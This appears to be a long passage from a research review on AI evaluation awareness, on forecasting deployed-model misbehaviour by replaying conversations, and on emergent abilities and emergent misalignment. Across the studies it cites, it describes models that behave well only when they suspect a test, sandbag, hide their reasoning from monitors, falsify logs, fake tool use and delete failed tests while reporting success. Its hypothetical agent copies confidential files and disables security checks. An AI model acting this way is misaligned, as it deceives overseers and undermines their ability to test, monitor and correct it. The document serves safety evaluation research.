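Heron, the hypothetical agent, copies confidential files only when it sees no sign of a test. A test can mislead in this way only if something inside the model responds differently to tests and to real work, and that difference changes what the model does. The model may or may not write in its reasoning that it seems to be under test. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for the internal signal, the written remark and the change in behaviour, although a measurement of one is often a poor guide to the others.

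A model that acts on a suspicion that it is being tested might underperform on a test of ability, as in the sandbagging audits, or it might appear safer and more cooperative than it is. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes between these two responses. The second is the greater threat to tests of propensity, because good behaviour is what the testers hope to see.

### Telling tests from real use

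The most direct measurement is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, did this with 500 conversations and 37 models that anyone can download. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger added about 0.07.

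Part of this skill is recognising the format of benchmark questions, which tend to have a distinctive layout and tone. Nayan and colleagues therefore also used 5,733 prompts in which that style appeared in both tests and real requests, and the best score fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had been labelling almost anything that looked like a benchmark as a test. This is partly good news for testers, because changing a test's format is easier than disguising its purpose.

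Asking a model whether it is being tested also puts the idea of a test into its input. A high score shows that the model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but it might never do so unprompted during ordinary work.

### A signal in the model's activity

A linear probe avoids asking. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six downloadable models from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair began with a statement that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At any given layer, a model represents a prompt x as a long list of numbers, a(x). Subtracting the evaluator list from the user list and averaging over the pairs gives a direction:

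v = (1/16) × Σ [a(user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)].

To score a new prompt, the researchers multiplied each number in a(x) by the matching number in v, added up the results and divided by the length of v. A high score means the activity resembles real use. They then tested the probe on real conversations and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, it separated the two with a score above 0.7 in every model. In the two Olmo models, whose developers publish the intermediate stages, the signal existed before any training to follow instructions and grew stronger with that training.

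The models rarely mentioned what the probe had detected. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to MASK questions, and another model judged whether the text showed any awareness of a test. The judge found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Prompts with a stronger internal signal were hardly more likely to produce a remark about being tested, with a correlation of at most 0.19. In four of the six models, a randomly chosen direction predicted these remarks better than the probe did.

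MASK questions differ from real conversations in style as well as purpose, so the probe may be responding partly to style, even though its training pairs were closely matched. Its result therefore does not establish that these models recognised the test without saying so. Pushing a model's activity towards the evaluator side while it wrote raised its average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction has some influence on what models write about tests. Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether it also affects how safely models behave.

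Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts so heavily that models did worse than chance at saying whether they were being tested. Probes could still separate test prompts from other prompts with a score above 0.98. A model can evidently carry information about its situation that it doesn't use when asked.

### What models write about tests

Most published rates of test recognition come from reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks these rates through the training of o3, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. During a stage that trained only ability and included no alignment exercises, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero.

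OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors that are not part of the task's story. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work, and it mentioned "Redwood", a safety research group, more often than "OpenAI". The researchers noticed this only after a lot of manual reading, and a search for words like "test" would have missed it.

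A remark about being tested also doesn't always reflect a settled belief. The model sometimes used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in either. The remarks also depended on what was at stake. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its release, and it mentioned being evaluated more often as training went on. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block release, the mentions did not increase.

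### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models may behave better in the runs where they mention a test because those runs contain the most obviously harmful requests. To find out whether awareness of the test itself affects behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness and keep the rest of the situation the same.

OpenAI reports that o3's remarks about alignment tests influenced how often it misbehaved. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, while adding it made such behaviour less common. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

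In 2025 Anthropic instead intervened on the internal signal, suppressing activity associated with tests in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. OpenAI counts Sonnet 4.5 and o3 as models whose awareness of being tested had already affected the results of alignment tests. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites earlier findings that the directions used for suppression overlap with those representing the user's intent, and that unrelated directions can work just as well. Some of the extra misbehaviour could therefore come from altering the model's view of the user, or just from disturbing the model. A before-and-after comparison needs a control in which testers disturb the model equally in some unrelated way.

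The simplest intervention is to change the prompt. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, which they complied with 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Since opposite statements had nearly the same effect, the models may have been reacting to a warning that the answer mattered, regardless of whether they believed they were being tested. Most individual models showed no clear change. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording had a statistically significant effect, and only one did when answers were graded by a cruder keyword search.

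The study also compared its measures of awareness across models. Of 15 correlations, the only significant one was between how well a model detected tests and how well it resisted changes in framing. With so few models, the study could have missed moderate correlations. Even so, the results don't justify using any one of these measures as a stand-in for the rest.

A small experiment from November 2026 found a much larger effect in a current model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested the model with a honeypot, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra sentence: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

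| Model | Runs with cheating, ordinary prompt | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence was the one most likely to show an effect, and the honeypot was one of only two on which Fable 5.2 cheated often. The model hardly cheated on nearly all the others, but it exploited a weakness in an ordinary programming benchmark that nobody had set as a trap, and it misdescribed some of its solutions. That pattern would fit a model that avoids recognisable traps but is still willing to cheat elsewhere. One honeypot and one benchmark task can't establish this, and peralice later withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model very paranoid.

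The extra sentence also revealed what the test was for, which may matter more than the word "benchmark". *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents the objective changed their results a great deal, while telling them they were under evaluation made no significant difference.

### What the model takes the test to be for

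Zhuang and Aranguri looked at this more closely in Qwen3-32B, a downloadable Chinese model. They chose 55 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, the ones that drew the most remarks about tests, and collected 500 answers to each. Another model sorted the answers by what Qwen3-32B had written about a test in its reasoning.

| What the reasoning said | Share of answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
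| The user is testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The remaining answers were too short to grade. The differences arise partly because some requests make the model both suspect a test and refuse. When Zhuang and Aranguri compared answers to the same requests, the model complied 57.3% of the time when it thought the test concerned its abilities and 25.2% when it thought the test concerned safety.

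To check whether the framing itself had an effect, the researchers took reasoning that had not mentioned a test, inserted a sentence and let the model continue. Ten of 11 inserted sentences had the predicted effect. The main comparison, between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse, produced a difference of 21.9 percentage points. However, the paper contradicts itself on whether the safety sentences increase compliance or refusals. Only an increase in refusals agrees with the rest of the results, so the passage reporting the opposite is probably a labelling mistake, but the experiment is weaker evidence until someone corrects the paper.

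These findings complicate any claim to have suppressed a given percentage of a model's test awareness. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen away from awareness, the share of remaining remarks that named no particular kind of test rose from 18.5% to 41.9%, while the share concerned only with safety fell from 43.9% to 37.7%. Testers could remove many remarks but leave much of the reasoning that accompanies refusal.

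Deleting a model's remark about being tested may not remove the suspicion either. When the researchers cut Qwen's reasoning off just before such a remark and let it continue, the same kind of remark returned in 66% of the continuations. In an earlier study of Kimi K2.5, the remark itself did seem to drive the change in behaviour. An intervention that works on one model may therefore give misleading results on another.

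### How often current models suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model believed it was being tested, let alone acted on that belief, but testers can assume in very few runs that the thought never arose. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so peralice's result is relevant to Mythos 5.2.

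Anthropic's own, narrower figure is 43%. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figures for other models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or it might only add a cautious sentence to the same answer. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers can't adjust the audit's results for it.

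*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic acknowledged this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness of being tested to near the level of American ones within months.

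Such remarks seem to be far rarer in real use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. The models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison with the test figures. But if suspicion of being tested improves a model's behaviour, it does so mostly during tests.

### What a clean record is worth

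Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is two-faced, meaning that it always behaves well when it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves in 5% of scenarios. The alternative is that the model always behaves well. If it never suspected a test, a two-faced model would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of getting through 100 scenarios without misbehaving. A clean record would then lower the tester's estimate from 10% to less than 0.1%.

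Now suppose that the model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios. A two-faced model then misbehaves in only 4% × 5%, or 0.2%, of them, and its chance of a clean record is 0.998^100, or about 81.9%. The probability that the model is two-faced falls only to

(0.10 × 0.819) / (0.10 × 0.819 + 0.90) = 8.3%.

The tester would need about 2,560 scenarios to get as much reassurance as from 100 that the model didn't suspect were tests. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. In the experiments, models often misbehaved despite their suspicion.

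A tester could discard every run in which the model voiced suspicion, but that would leave only four runs out of 100. If the model failed in none of the four, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence, compared with 3% if it failed in none of the 100. The four runs might also be unusual in some way, and the model may have been suspicious in them without writing it down.

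Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to judge the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered its own results unreliable, according to Heidari and colleagues, who cite Anthropic. Declining was reasonable, because a favourable verdict would have rested on behaviour that the model might show only under test, and the model's remarks alone did not prove that it behaved badly elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026) has since warned that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test may appear harmless in testing and act differently after release.

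Bad behaviour is usually more informative than good behaviour, because a model has the most reason to behave when it suspects a test. In one of OpenAI's tests, a late training version of o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. It took the misaligned action in 95.2% of runs and showed metagaming in 54.9%, so at least half of the runs contained both, and suspicion was not enough to stop the misbehaviour.

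The exception is a model that misunderstands what the testers want. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognise an alignment test but conclude that it should follow every instruction, however dangerous. Such a model may behave worse in the test than it would for an ordinary user, but the misbehaviour is still evidence of a weakness, because an attacker can describe a real request as an exercise. Nayan and colleagues found that calling a situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 30 percentage points.

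### When models stop mentioning the test

A fall in the rate of such remarks may not be a reason for more confidence in a model. In OpenAI's log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs in the late training version of o3 to 2.7% in the released one, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. The company was still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations. Other tests did not show the same improvement. In a test of false claims about an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

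The second explanation is plausible because the internal signal and the written remarks were only weakly linked in the models that Heidari and colleagues studied. *where we are on evaluation awareness* also cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it knew about a test but showed no sign of this in its reasoning. Training a model not to remark on tests could make the problem worse, since OpenAI warns that penalising written reasoning or probe readings may teach a model to avoid detection. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

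A fall in stated awareness would be more reassuring if the tests had also become more realistic and the internal signal had weakened. It would be even more reassuring to have evidence that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, a property cheema calls "evaluation invariance". Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude. It allows the model to say that it may be under test, but advises it to act as though the consequences could be real. If a model reliably did so, a 96% rate of suspicion would have little effect on the results. Until testers can show that it does, they have some reason to prefer a model that voices its suspicions, because they at least know which runs to discount.

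## Comparing test results with behaviour in real use

A developer can check whether its tests predict real behaviour by recording a forecast before it releases a model, then comparing the forecast with counts of what the model does after release. OpenAI has done this with a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations with an unreleased model. Real conversations lack most of the signs that models use to recognise a test.

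### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and strips out information that identifies the users.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
3. The unreleased model writes a new reply.
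4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and another model grades each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders count the same misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran the main test of the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hate speech, invented facts and lies about what a tool had returned. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the results cover only part of real use.

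The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they could not have fitted these forecasts to the results. But OpenAI did not have the improved forecasts when it decided to release the model.

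### How close the forecasts came

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
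| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2 had. OpenAI says that the largest errors can be roughly ten times the typical one, and the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. Five of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, all of them too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

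OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content use difficult prompts, picked from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, the share of difficult prompts about violent crime that drew an unsafe answer rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use such answers fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. Both results may be right, because a model can get better at handling common requests and worse at handling the hardest ones, which may matter more for catastrophic misuse.

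The simulation compared less well with a much cruder forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours and less accurate for nine, and it was no better overall by the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues had registered. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI argues that these are the most important ones to predict correctly. That is reasonable, but a forecast of no change will inevitably do badly where there was a change, and a developer can't know before release which behaviours those will be.

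### Calculator hacking

OpenAI found one new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over these releases, which it calls "calculator hacking". GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and says calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in real use.

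When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, the new model showed a habit that the old one had not. The automated audit would have flagged it before release. This is probably the best argument for the method, because nobody had to think of the behaviour in advance. But it is a single case that the researchers examined afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Calculator hacking was also the behaviour that the simulation misjudged by a factor of 21 in GPT-5.4. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. This kept the model and the mix of conversations the same, so any large difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself. They found that most of the biggest errors came from there. They suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve users, which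 they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real conditions, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Whether the replayed conversations look like tests

Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of each group of ordinary tests as tests. Many of the mislabelled real conversations were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

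Remarks about being tested followed the same pattern. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own release. The similar percentages are good evidence that replaying conversations removes the obvious signs of a test. But they don't rule out that a new model, continuing an older model's conversations, could learn to treat the older model's replies as a sign of a simulation.

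### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models, so a behaviour at that rate would appear once per sample on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. In a billion messages a day, it would happen 5,000 times.

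A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than a known kind before researchers can count on finding it. When the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed they would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Under that assumption, finding none ruled out only those that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies.

Catastrophic failures may be far rarer. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, and its developer simulates a million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

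1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

If a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a developer who simulates one million will probably not see it. At a billion conversations a day in real use, the failure would happen about 100 times daily. The developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. If it did appear once in the simulated million, the developer would estimate a rate of one in a million, which is ten times too high.

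Williams and colleagues suggest something like importance sampling, which would draw more of the sample from conversations that are likely to go wrong. The developer would need some idea of which conversations those are. Even then, the method could miss failures that arise when people use a model's new ability, because the old conversations may not involve it.

The forecasts also depend on the graders. If the graders can't recognise some form of deception, they will leave it out of the counts both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate. To check for misalignment, the graders read the model's written reasoning, but Williams and colleagues warn that this reasoning may become less revealing in future models.

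### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services, many of which have changed since the session. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools. It could see the tools' outputs from the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up similar tool calls from other sessions, and read online services without changing them. The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex and replayed them with GPT-5.5 before its release.

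Researchers tested the simulation's realism by showing a judging model one real and one simulated ending to the same session and asking which was real. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that this judge missed. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works.

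OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated internal Codex work, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists Deployment Simulation among its current methods.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't normally see private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour were also right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

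This is surprisingly good for data two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The old conversations even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the same rate as in real use. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

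WildChat is a much poorer guide to how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment behaviours, which include those six, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. It is still plausible that errors were larger for those six behaviours.

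Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four developers. A judge checked each model's replies to 10,000 prompts for any misaligned behaviour. The resulting ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to draw out high-stakes misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. One explanation is that everyday failures are a good indicator of high-stakes ones. The other, which they call more cautious, is that ordinary faults such as poor refusals and made-up facts largely determine Petri's overall scores. In that case, a good overall score would be weaker evidence about high-stakes behaviour than it appears. They don't know which explanation is correct.

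Outsiders can sometimes study agents' real sessions directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own work. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of overstating success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Such studies don't need a simulation, but they can't begin until people are using the agent.

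### Agents that do worse in tests

In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen compared agents' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models they studied had a lower success rate in the tests than in real situations that called for a similar decision.

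By contrast, Heron, the hypothetical agent, behaves more carefully when it recognises a test. Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that agents often misjudge what a test is for. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. If a test includes a warning to see whether an agent will stop, an agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence might carry on, even though it would have stopped for a real user.

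That association is weak evidence because it comes from only six models, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference to their success rate. Telling them the correct objective substantially raised it, and telling them a wrong one substantially lowered it. Beliefs about the objective can therefore change the results, but this doesn't prove that they explain the whole gap. For example, if the warnings were harder to interpret in the tests than in real use, agents would do worse in the tests whatever they thought the objective was.

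The finding complicates the common worry that models look safer than they are because they behave better under test. A model that adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the testers want can look safer or less safe than it is, depending on its guess, so testers can't correct for test awareness by taking a fixed amount off every good score. They could tell each agent the true objective, but the test would then measure whether the agent follows a rule that someone has just pointed out. In real use, the agent often has to notice the rule for itself.

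Hsu and Arnesen compared average success rates. An agent that does better on average in real use than in tests may still do something disastrous in a rare situation, so a low test score isn't a safe worst-case estimate either.

Tests can track real use more closely when their designers start from real failures. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents and built new tests based on them. The company reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and it recommends that tests match the mix and length of real tasks. However, this method relies on failures that someone has already seen.

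## Abilities and behaviour that first appear after testing

Some failures can't have been recorded yet, because the model or conditions that would produce them don't exist. Researchers often call such things "emergent". In machine learning, the word usually describes an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, often with an abrupt jump in between. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that other fields use the word somewhat differently, usually to mean behaviour that arises only when many parts interact or when people use a system at scale. A traffic jam is emergent in this sense, and testing a single car could not reveal it.

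When abilities appear abruptly, a developer can't easily predict what next year's model will do from tests of this year's. Testing the right model in isolation can also mislead, because some behaviour develops through interaction. The hypothetical Heron learned to switch off security checks over months of keeping notes and exchanging messages with other companies' agents.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

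Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they had about 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and then their scores jumped. The largest GPT-3 also did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was to blame, which suggested that larger models of the same kind would fail too. But PaLM, a later model of broadly the same design, beat chance after training with about eight times as much computation.

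In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. If an answer counts only when every token is right, and each token is right with probability p, then an answer of L tokens counts with probability roughly p^L, so a steady rise in p can look like a sudden jump in the score.

The same arithmetic applies to a task with ten steps, all of which have to succeed:

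| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten | Expected successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 11% | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | 17 |
| 95% | 60% | 30 |

If a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right, raising its success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task more than fivefold. At 60% per step, a test of 50 attempts has a 74% chance of recording no success at all. Testers who saw that result would probably conclude that the model can't do the task, even though it already gets each step right more often than not.

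Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they counted wrong digits in GPT-3's sums instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models gave the right answer rose with model size while their scores stayed flat. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no chain of steps. But multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one family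 of models by the probability they gave each option, the jumps disappeared. According to a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), smoother measures remove some jumps but not all.

The dispute matters less for catastrophic risk than it might seem. Someone who completes nine of the ten steps in making a weapon has no weapon, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to judge harm. A sudden rise in that score is then a sudden rise in danger, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. The smooth measure is useful for early warning, but only if forecasters know the steps in advance and can test each one. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but a single difficult step can keep a model's score at zero until it can do that step, and an agent that corrects its mistakes can do better than the formula predicts.

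*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that researchers can use the amount of training to predict a model's average error at guessing the next token quite well, but have had much less success predicting specific abilities.

### Forecasts of hacking ability

AISI has published forecasts of how long a security task, measured in human working time, the best models can usually complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length, called the time horizon, was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

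These differences in growth rate produce large gaps within a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. A year later, the best models would handle tasks of about 45 minutes if that length doubled every eight months, or about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. If the faster trend held, a government that planned its defences around the slower one would expect the 94-minute level about eight months after models had reached it.

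The February estimate had looked fairly reliable. Leaving out any one model still gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate data on software tasks gave 4.2. But such checks only measure how much an estimate depends on the data already collected, so they can't show whether the next model will follow the trend. AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model of past results, and did not know whether the two new models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

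The test was also becoming too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI could still calculate a time horizon only because it capped the tokens that models could use. For most tasks, the human times were experts' estimates rather than measurements. These results are little help in predicting when a model will cross a particular threshold, or how it would do against a network with active defenders.

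A model's abilities can also change from one version to the next, so an accurate test result can soon be out of date. After testing Mythos Preview before deployment, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. One of these was the attack on an industrial control system, where the best models up to February had averaged fewer than two of the seven steps. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts.

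### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Further training can change a model in ways that seem unrelated to what it is being taught. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code itself.

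The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original rates of misaligned answers were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how broad the change was.

A developer might well miss such a change. It would check that the fine-tuned model could do its new job, and perhaps rerun the usual safety benchmark. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a smaller model by training it on risky financial advice, then tested the model with StrongREJECT. The benchmark gave no strong sign that anything was wrong, because it contains only harmful requests, while the affected model gives harmful answers to harmless questions.

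In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each set of advice also caused broad misalignment. So did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, even though the model received only a score and no examples of bad behaviour to copy.

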